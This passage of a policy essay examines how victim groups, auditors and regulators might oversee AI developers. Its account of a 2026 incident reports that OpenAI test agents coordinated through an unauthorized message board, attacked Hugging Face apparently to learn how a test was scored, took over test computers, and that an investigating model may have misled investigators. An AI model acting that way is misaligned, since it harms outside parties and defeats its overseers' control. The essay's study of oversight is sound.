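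Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal plans but hid them from her family and her therapist. Reiley told Scripps News that she "won't and can't know" whether Sophie would have been more likely to confide in a person without the chatbot. A study of many users might show how often people turn to a chatbot instead of someone who could help, but it couldn't show what Sophie would have done.

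OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, it would add about 800,000 people to the weekly count. OpenAI also decides which conversations count as dangerous and which replies count as good. It estimated that a new model gave 65 percent fewer replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. Even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

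Publishing these figures was useful, and OpenAI could have kept them private. But a victim group can't check them or require OpenAI to repeat the measurement the same way next year, and OpenAI says later figures may not be comparable. A group that wants to know whether ChatGPT is becoming safer must rely on the company's account or find someone with the power to demand the data.

### What 43 disputes suggest

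Pi and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on which challenges to AI succeed. They found 87 candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or institution, and stopped adding cases when more of them revealed no new patterns. This left 43 cases. One researcher coded them all, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed some evidence, and resolved these together.

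Five factors recurred in the outcomes.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| **Tangible harm with a traceable cause** | Workday's applicants struggled because many employers had used its software |
| **Allies and publicity** | Deepfake survivors and public interest groups won the Take It Down Act |
| **The cost of giving way** | British officials could easily return to teachers' grades |
| **Power to enforce a decision** | Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, largely avoided paying European fines |
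| **How challengers frame the problem** | Idaho benefit recipients argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts |

Strength in one factor didn't make up for weakness in another, and the importance of each factor changed over time. Idaho, for example, refused to reveal the formula its algorithm used to set disabled people's care budgets, calling it a trade secret. The recipients won a settlement in 2017 by arguing about fair procedure instead of the formula. After that, enforcement mattered most. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the state still hadn't fully carried out the settlement in 2026.

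The study can't give a success rate because Pi and colleagues chose cases for their variety and relied on public sources. Those sources overrepresent disputes that attracted attention and omit injuries that nobody noticed.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, come closer to measuring how often victims get redress. They used an AI model to classify the responses to 1,060 reported AI incidents. In 51 percent of cases, those responsible for the harm issued some public communication. Only 15 percent of cases involved any remedy, and 6 percent mentioned compensation. But these are shares of reported incidents, and the total number of incidents is unknown here too. The true share of victims who receive compensation could be higher, since settlements can be confidential, but counting unnoticed injuries would lower it.

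In three of the 43 cases, campaigns against anticipated harms attracted public attention but did not get what they demanded. Campaigners opposed face recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google employees opposed a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Pi and colleagues give two reasons. The feared harms had mostly not happened yet, so people disagreed about who would be responsible and felt less urgency. The demands also threatened interests that the institutions badly wanted to protect, including a large investment in security, a binding contract and the AI industry's commercial plans.

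Campaigns can succeed even when the harm hasn't happened yet. In 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, persuaded by a coalition of 26 organizations, voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using face recognition before the technology became widespread. The coalition could cite decades of surveillance abuses against activists and minorities, so the experience of people harmed by older technologies in effect served as evidence about a newer one. The supervisors also had authority over the agencies. Groups harmed by today's chatbots could likewise provide evidence about later products that work in similar ways, but their experience would be weaker evidence about a catastrophe unlike anything they had suffered.

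## Can they oversee systems in the lab and disasters that have not happened?

An AI developer makes many of its most important safety decisions before any customer uses a model. It decides how to train the model, which tests to run, which results are good enough and what to do when something goes wrong in the lab. Families who later blame the model for a death can challenge those decisions in court, but they usually don't know what the developer decided or why. If a model can do serious damage inside the lab or soon after its release, a group that starts work only after someone is injured will be too late to prevent it.

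### What an overseer needs to see

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes upstream information, about how a developer built and tested an AI system, from downstream information, about how people use it and what happens to them. Victims have some downstream information but almost no upstream information.

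| What an overseer needs | Who holds it | What victims can add |
|---|---|---|
| **Test results, including failures** | The developer | Nothing before release |
| **Decisions about training and release** | The developer | Nothing, unless a lawsuit or a leak reveals them |
| **Safeguards and monitoring** | The developer | Conversations in which a safeguard failed |
| **Incidents inside the lab** | The developer | Nothing, unless the incident harms an outsider |
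| **Effects on users** | The developer and businesses that use its models | Chat logs and knowledge of what happened afterwards |

A chat log can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the developer had seen the same failure in testing and released the model anyway. A family may get that evidence through a lawsuit, but by then the developer may have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

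Victims can contribute most in the area the last row covers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects information about a system's effects in real use, which makes the Human Line Project's files more valuable.

Expert testers who see only the finished model can also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but an incident at OpenAI that summer supports it.

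### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Over six days, about 700 attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Outside investigators concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the test calculated scores.

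OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it was over and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

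There was no bereaved group to raise the alarm, because nobody had died and families did not use the agents. The victim was a technology company, which was much better equipped than a family to recognize an attack. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have had reason to complain.

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. Greenblatt and two other investigators talked to staff, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

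Even so, the investigators could not answer some of the most important questions, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the week of July 7 to 13. On July 19, agents took over some of the computers that OpenAI used for its tests. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the technology company noze, points out that no independent party has investigated that episode.

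The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. Each of them would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish them all, so they relied heavily on AI to do the reading. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services and warned that depending on AI could weaken their findings. The main model they used had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

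A volunteer group could not have done this work even if OpenAI had invited it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than 30 times what STOP Foodborne Illness took in during 2024.

### California sues over a risk to the public

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI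 replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public at large, so this kind of claim is better suited to a danger in the lab than a family's lawsuit over a particular death is. If the court accepts his argument, a state could act before anyone dies.

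But the state still needed evidence, and much of it came from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's reports about its difficulty supervising agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued in October had also cited OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa made the testing of agents a separate claim. A company that sees its disclosures quoted in nine lawsuits may publish less, which is a good reason to make such reports compulsory. Legal powers don't guarantee cooperation, either. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

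### Expert auditors can be captured too

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to build a system of independent verification organizations, licensed groups of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before testing, an organization would list the evidence it needed, and if the company objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the organization could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding documents.

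Some states have started to create such bodies. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits that cover catastrophic risks. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets organizations qualify as official verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut can choose up to five organizations for a pilot program.

These organizations would have the expertise that victim groups lack, but they could lose their independence. AI developers currently choose their evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors trusted the top ratings, even on securities backed by risky mortgages. Under the proposed remedy, developers would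 have to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator.

Besides money, another problem is that few people can do this work, and many of them share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI with the developers' staff. The president of STOP Foodborne Illness came to trust a beef company after befriending its owners. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab could come to trust its managers in a similar way.

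Experts' agendas can narrow as well. Kalkar and colleagues criticize the new audit laws and proposals for concentrating on catastrophes and neglecting more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk that a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control over a model will kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government would not act on a chatbot that encouraged suicides, however many families it affected. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organizations that work on AI evaluation, so they could gain from a larger market for it, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of capture.

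Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the evidence that a model is dangerous can itself be a trade secret.

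Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and would publish their results. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An earlier METR review shows that an evaluator can be critical even on restrictive terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, although the reviewers called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR deserves credit for writing that, and Anthropic for allowing it. But a company with a veto can still block a later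 review, just as the Post Office got rid of Second Sight.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it would need the company's permission to do another, as one reader objected on the forum LessWrong in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

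Victim groups have no such access to lose, so they can criticize a timid auditor more freely, but they may not know when an auditor has been timid. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company and the body supervising auditors would see the full findings. The public would get a short statement on each evaluation and combined results from many evaluations, so bereaved parents would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence.

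### Japan's atomic bomb survivors

Victims may be better at explaining why a future disaster must not happen than at inspecting the technology that could cause it. Survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have spent seventy years explaining why nuclear weapons must not be used again.

The bombs killed more than 100,000 people. For the next decade survivors got little help, and many hid their past because employers and possible spouses feared the effects of radiation. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of them died that September. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In August 1956 survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation of their local groups.

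Nihon Hidankyo wanted medical care and compensation for survivors and the abolition of nuclear weapons. It helped win a series of laws on medical care and other support, starting in 1957, but kept campaigning against the weapons. Its members told their stories in schools and sent delegations to United Nations disarmament sessions. In the 1960s Japan's antinuclear movement split over whether to condemn Soviet nuclear tests as well as American ones. The dispute also divided survivors in Hiroshima, but the national confederation continued.

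No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. When Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, the Nobel Committee credited atomic bomb survivors with helping to establish a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using these weapons is morally unacceptable. It is hard to know how much this belief restrained governments, since they also feared retaliation. But fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation when the opponent has no nuclear weapons. For example, the United States accepted failure in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using theirs. The survivors probably contributed to that restraint by making people understand what the bombs do to human beings.

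Survivors have had less success in getting governments to give up nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning the weapons, and its preamble refers to the survivors' suffering. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection.

Nihon Hidankyo is also running out of survivors. Terumi Tanaka, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Nagasaki, was 92 when he gave its Nobel lecture. By March 2025 Japan had fewer than 100,000 officially recognized survivors, with an average age of about 86. Survivors' children have taken on some of the work. Recordings will preserve the testimony, but survivors who have died can't respond when a government makes a new argument.

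### When there are no survivors yet

Nihon Hidankyo shows that victims can campaign for people who have not yet been harmed, and can keep campaigning for far longer than most victim groups have lasted. Its members could speak with authority about a future nuclear war because they had experienced the same kind of weapon. Modern bombs can be much more powerful, but they still kill through blast, burns and radiation.

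The families who blame chatbots for their children's deaths have no such experience with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. They can say that a company ignored warnings or released a product without enough testing, and the same failings could contribute to a much larger disaster. But an engineer could reasonably answer that a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager is a poor guide to what hundreds of agents might do to a power grid.

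Survivors' foresight has limits even with a closely related technology. Nihon Hidankyo, rightly or wrongly, called for an end to nuclear power only in 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima plant changed its position.

Its central demand was also unusually easy to monitor, because nobody can secretly drop a nuclear bomb on a city, whereas a developer can train a dangerous model without any outsider knowing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks what happens inside nuclear facilities. Its inspectors have legal rights of access in most countries, though even they do not inspect the arsenals of the nuclear-armed states. If AI followed the same pattern, victims would help explain why limits matter, while trained inspectors would check whether developers respected them.

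A group that claims to speak for future victims cannot ask them what they want. Delaying a powerful model might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a treatment for people who are already ill. Those patients are potential victims too, and bereaved parents have no special authority to choose between them and the people the model might harm.

The contamination of the *Lucky Dragon*, a fishing boat, suggests that a small accident can warn people of a larger disaster. The crew's injuries were tiny in scale compared with Hiroshima, but they made the danger of the new hydrogen bombs real to millions of people. The Hugging Face break-in was a similar warning about AI agents, but it had no injured person whose story the public could follow. Pi and colleagues found that campaigns against harms that had not yet happened did poorly, and a warning without a human victim may be easier to forget.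 But waiting for a victim would mean accepting an injury that better oversight might have prevented, and the first serious AI accident might be larger than the *Lucky Dragon*'s.

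## What arrangements would make their oversight last?

Most victim groups have relied on things they could easily lose, such as a founder's savings, a helpful judge or reporters' interest. Several governments have given outside groups steadier support, including a right to an official answer, payment for their work and a public official who helps bereaved families. Lawmakers designed most of these arrangements for other harms, but some already cover AI companies, and they could adapt the rest.

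### A right to an answer

In the UK, a regulator can ignore a letter from a bereaved parent, but it must answer a super-complaint from certain organizations publicly and by a deadline. Parliament created the procedure in 2002 for consumer bodies that a minister had approved, and gave the competition regulator 90 days to say how it would respond.

Some super-complaints have had large but slow effects. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who could never have claimed on it. Banks eventually paid customers about £38 billion, mostly because of action by other regulators, courts and claims companies. In 2016 the consumer group Which? complained to the payments regulator about fraudsters who trick people into sending them bank transfers. Banks did not have to reimburse most of these victims until October 2024.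 Both organizations had staff who could keep pursuing the problem for years after the regulator's first response.

On December 31, 2025, a similar procedure came into force for online services, which the communications regulator Ofcom supervises. The UK Government's *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) set four tests. A group must represent users or the public, be able to act independently of the services, routinely contribute to public discussion as an expert on online safety, and take account of Ofcom's guidance. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the group qualifies and then 90 days to answer the complaint, though it can pause the countdown while it waits for more information. It must publish its reasons but does not have to act.

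Nobody had used the procedure by July 16, 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Six months is a short time to gather evidence that a regulator can verify, but the tests may also keep new groups out. Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) records a warning from Which? that a new organization dealing with an emerging harm may have no long history of commenting on it. Ofcom replied that groups must pass every test but could raise concerns with it in other ways. A British equivalent of the Human Line Project would have struggled to qualify in its first year, when it knew about a harm that few others had noticed.

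A new group can get around this by working with an established one, because Ofcom assesses only the organization that leads a joint complaint. Only the leader must then wait six months before complaining again. Families could therefore supply cases to an experienced charity without delaying a later complaint of their own, although the charity would have more say over which injuries the complaint described.

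Ofcom can reject a complaint if a UK court is considering any part of the same matter, so one family's lawsuit could hold up a warning about a product that people are still using. The group can resubmit the complaint once the case is over. The rule covers only UK courts, so the American lawsuits against OpenAI would not block a complaint.

The Molly Rose Foundation could probably pass the tests. Molly Russell's family and friends founded it after she died in 2017, aged 14, having seen self-harm material online. It has written to Ofcom's chief executive to urge an investigation of Meta, after reports that the company's guidelines let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. It has also criticized Ofcom, which its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) describes as seemingly "unable or unwilling to grasp the threat posed by suicide offences". A super-complaint has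 to concern a service or the company that provides it, so the foundation could use one to seek a public answer about Meta's chatbots, but not about Ofcom's failings.

However, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the service meets the act's definitions. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, reports that in January 2026 Ofcom opened investigations into X, over its Grok chatbot, and into the company behind Joi.com, another AI service. Ofcom did this without a super-complaint, so super-complaints will probably matter more for harms that have not yet become a scandal.

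### Complaints and collective lawsuits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act offers a broader but weaker right. Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to think someone has broken the act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. A family needs neither a lawyer nor a record of expertise. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the article sets no deadline for an answer. The complaint must also concern a duty that already applies, and the act introduces its duties in stages.

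It is even harder to complain about the general-purpose models that developers such as OpenAI and Google build. Article 89 gives businesses that build products on these models a right to complain to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't give that right to the people who use the products.

Representative actions are more powerful. A 2020 EU directive lets approved nonprofits sue a company on behalf of consumers, either to stop an unlawful practice or to win compensation. A nonprofit that seeks only to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. This could help with probabilistic harm, because the court would decide whether the company broke a rule without having to work out which deaths its product caused. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

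Anyone claiming compensation would still face the usual problems of proving causation. The losing side also generally pays the winner's legal costs, so losing a case against a large developer could ruin a small group.

The table shows the rights in force in December 2026.

| Right | In force since | Who can use it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK consumer super-complaint** | 2003 | Consumer bodies that a minister has approved | A public response within 90 days |
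| **UK online safety super-complaint** | December 31, 2025 | Organizations that pass four tests | A published response, normally within 120 days |
| **Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act** | August 2, 2026 | Anyone | The authority takes the complaint into account |
| **EU representative action** | June 2023, and August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act | Approved nonprofit organizations | A court ruling, unless the two sides settle |

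Each of these rights depends on a capable authority or court to act on a group's complaint, and many countries lack one. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 28 had independent oversight bodies for AI.

### Paying groups for useful work

California has an unusual way to fund consumer groups with companies' money without letting the companies choose the groups. Insurers there need approval to raise many of their rates. Under a law voters passed in 1988, a group that intervenes in a rate case and makes a "substantial contribution" can claim its costs, usually from the insurer. The state's Public Utilities Commission has a similar program for energy, water and telephone cases, and utilities recover the cost through customers' bills.

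The insurance program paid $643,530 in 2024, $1,514,935 in 2025 and $322,177 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Total Compensation Awarded to Intervenor* (2026). Consumer Watchdog received nearly all of the 2025 total. In *California insurance commissioner targets Consumer Watchdog fees*, Walters (2025) counted 26 cases that earned the group nearly $1.4 million that year, or roughly $54,000 each. A victim group could hire an engineer for several months with $54,000, but it could not plan a permanent staff around an income that more than doubles one year and falls sharply the next.

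It is hard to tell how much consumers get for the money. Consumer Watchdog cites $6 billion in rate increases averted over 22 years. The California Department of Insurance (2026) credits its own experts with saving Californians $6.6 billion in premiums between 2019 and 2025, and some of the same reductions may appear in both figures. The department also notes that it cut a request from Farmers Insurance from 6.9 percent to about 1.5 percent without any payment to an outside group. This shows that regulators can do the work alone, but they may be more careful when they know a group could challenge them.

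The program's main weakness is that the official whose decisions a group contests also decides whether the group gets paid. In May and June 2025 the department denied claims worth $324,760 from Consumer Watchdog and another group, saying the groups had not contributed substantially to new insurance rules. That was about half of what the program had paid in all of 2024. Both groups sued (Von Kaenel, 2025, *Consumer groups sue California to recoup compensation for fire insurance work*). A less determined group might have avoided offending the commissioner.

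Insurers object that one group dominates the program. Their trade association told The Answer San Diego that Consumer Watchdog had "a monopoly on this cash cow" (*‘Rewarding delay:’ CA insurance ‘intervenor’ collected big fees in ‘25*). The insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, has proposed new rules, partly to spread the money among more groups (Insurance Journal, 2026). His department submitted them in April 2026 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner Lara advances first overhaul of intervenor process in 35 years*, 2026). Consumer Watchdog's president replied that making payment harder to get would drive groups away.

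He has a point, because a new group already has to do the work before it can claim its costs. Small advances to newcomers would do more for competition than stricter conditions would. An AI version of the program could pay victim groups for contributing to rules such as the ones Colorado is now drafting. Developers could fund it, and a judge or another official outside the agency could decide the awards.

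### A foundation that tobacco companies paid for

The Truth Initiative received its money in advance. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, and the agreement required them to fund a new foundation to prevent youth smoking. The foundation began work in 1999 as the American Legacy Foundation and ran advertisements that portrayed tobacco companies as manipulative.

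Smoking among students fell from 25.3 percent to 18.0 percent between 1999 and 2002. A team led by the economist Matthew Farrelly compared areas where young people had seen more or fewer of these advertisements, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the fall. That is 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The estimate is plausible, but cigarette prices and local campaigns were also changing, and the foundation's president was one of the researchers.

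The tobacco companies' money came with two conditions. Payments of about $300 million a year for public education would continue after 2003 only if the companies in the settlement still held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market. They didn't, so the payments stopped, and the foundation has since relied largely on money it had saved and invested. The settlement also barred the foundation from "vilification" of any company. Lorillard, a cigarette maker, challenged the foundation's advertisements under this clause, and the foundation did not win the case until 2006, in Delaware's highest court.

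The foundation is a weak model for oversight in other ways. It educates the public but has no power to inspect tobacco companies. Associations of state officials chose six of its first eleven directors, and those six chose the other five. The settlement reserved no seats for smokers or their families.

If the states suing OpenAI settle, they could improve on this by demanding a single payment large enough for a group to fund itself from the investment income, with no clause that restricts criticism. At a 4 percent annual return, for example, $50 million would provide $2 million a year, close to STOP Foodborne Illness's 2024 revenue.

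### Permanent help for bereaved families

Bereaved families often have to learn how an investigation works while they are planning a funeral. Britain tried to address this after a campaign by relatives of the 97 Liverpool football fans who died as a result of a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield in 1989. Police blamed the fans, but a 2012 inquiry found that officers had covered up their own mistakes. Inquests in 2016 found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

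In 2024 Parliament created an Independent Public Advocate, an official who helps victims of major disasters. The advocate explains inquests and inquiries to families, helps them get information from public bodies, and can publish reports. This gives families help before they have found each other or raised any money. But the advocate cannot act as a family's lawyer or order anyone to hand over documents.

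The advocate starts work only when a minister declares a major incident, which must have killed or seriously harmed a significant number of people. A stadium disaster clearly qualifies, but suicides that families blame on chatbots happen one at a time in different towns. An AI version of the office would therefore need to act on a pattern of similar cases.

The Hillsborough families also wanted a law requiring officials to tell the truth. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would impose a duty of candor on public authorities and officials and make some breaches a crime. It would also give bereaved families legal aid, whatever their income, at any inquest involving a public authority. The House of Commons approved it on July 14, 2026. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the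 House of Lords was expected to approve it within weeks.

UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, last updated on November 26, shows the bill still in the Lords. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, lists a briefing for a further Lords stage in December. Public officials therefore did not yet have this duty at the start of December.

JUSTICE also wants Parliament to strengthen the offense of misleading the public, which requires proof that someone suffered actual harm. That would be hard to prove when the harm is probabilistic, because an official could conceal a danger without anyone being able to identify whom it had injured.

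The bill would do little about AI developers. Keoghs' *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament* (2026) notes that the bill will affect organizations that carry out public functions, so it might cover a company that runs a service for the government. It would not require a company to be candid about an ordinary chatbot. If no public authority was involved, a family at an inquest into a chatbot-related suicide might not get the new legal aid either. An equivalent law for AI could require developers to give investigators the relevant chat logs and any earlier warnings about the same failure.

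### Rules for the groups themselves

A group that receives legal rights or public money should have to show that it deserves them. The EU requires organizations that bring representative actions across borders to be nonprofit, to have been publicly active for at least a year, to be free of businesses' influence, and to publish their sources of funding. Under the UK's more lenient online safety rules, a group can qualify even if it takes money from the services it complains about or has their representatives in its governance, though Ofcom encourages groups to disclose these ties.

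Advocacy groups should have to disclose exactly how much they receive from AI developers, because groups have often published ranges so wide that nobody could tell how dependent they were. The disclosures should include gifts from developers' foundations and executives. Leaders should also say whether a settlement restricts what they can tell the public, even if they can't reveal its terms.

A victim group with official rights should take no money from the developers it watches. Disclosing donations would not be enough, since it would not have protected Nancy Donley of STOP Foodborne Illness from the suspicion that a donor had influenced her. The ban would be too harsh on a group with no other income, so it needs to come with public payments or a settlement fund. Money from companies that would profit from a particular remedy, such as sellers of age checks, also needs a limit.

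Injured people and their relatives should elect some of the board, with seats reserved for different kinds of injury. If bereaved parents held every seat, adults with delusions could lose every vote on priorities. A developer could encourage friendly users to join and vote, so the group would need to check that voters had been harmed or were close relatives of someone who had, much as the Human Line Project already interviews newcomers.

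No group should have an exclusive right to speak for victims. The UK's online safety procedure is better in this respect than the older consumer one because it has no fixed list of organizations that can complain (Ofcom, *Online safety super-complaints*, 2026). Regulators will have to read some repetitive complaints, but a rival group can object when the best-known one makes a poor bargain, as happened with OpenAI's ballot measure in California.

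Companies can learn useful things by consulting outsiders, but this can't replace independent groups, because the company chooses whom to ask and can ignore the answers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. It found that companies consult outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law.

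### Who should do what

The earlier cases suggest dividing the work of oversight among victim groups, technical auditors and regulators. This is an inference from their strengths and failures, since no country has tried the whole arrangement for AI.

| Task | Victim groups | Technical auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect harm** | Collect cases and notice patterns | Test how often a model repeats the behavior | Require incident reports and link them to health records |
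| **Obtain information** | Identify what to ask for | Inspect models, tests and safeguards inside the company | Compel the company to hand over records |
| **Judge conduct** | Explain the injury and challenge weak findings | Compare the company's work with a technical standard | Decide whether the company broke the law |
| **Bring consequences** | File complaints, sue and return if nothing changes | Publish findings and check repairs | Fine the company or order changes |

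Suppose a group receives 30 reports of a chatbot telling people to stop taking psychiatric medicine. The group cannot tell whether this is common, so it files a formal complaint. The regulator orders the developer to give an auditor access, and the auditor finds that the chatbot gives this advice in 2 percent of long test conversations on the subject. The regulator orders the developer to fix the problem. Six months later, users are still reporting it, so the group asks for the same test again.

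The arrangement can fail if any of the three does nothing. Xiao and colleagues describe a New York City law that makes employers publish audits of AI hiring tools but doesn't make them fix the problems the audits find. Only 4 percent of the AI incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied led to the end of a product or feature. Auditors and regulators would have to act on dangers that arise inside a lab without any complaint from victims, though a victim group could later ask whether they had.

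Official recognition may make a group less critical. It may soften its language to remain eligible, and its staff may spend so much time answering consultations that they stop looking for new injuries. The National Federation of SubPostmasters had official recognition and still defended Horizon, although its dependence on the Post Office's money probably also contributed.

Some recognized groups have continued to challenge officials. Hillsborough Law Now's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill 2025* (2025) says that the campaign worked closely with the government for more than a year. Bereaved families still pressed ministers until the ministers agreed that the bill would cover the intelligence services. This pressure delayed a bill the families had wanted for years. Consumer Watchdog sued the official who controlled its payments. Both groups had strong reasons of their own to keep fighting,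 and a new group with a small staff might give in more easily.

Independent decisions about money and eligibility would reduce this danger, but critics also need a way to raise concerns without relying on a group that has become timid. The UK's online safety procedure only partly provides this. A mother who thinks the leading charity has grown too close to a developer can report her concerns to Ofcom, but she cannot make a super-complaint herself. She would first have to find or start another organization that Ofcom accepts as an expert.
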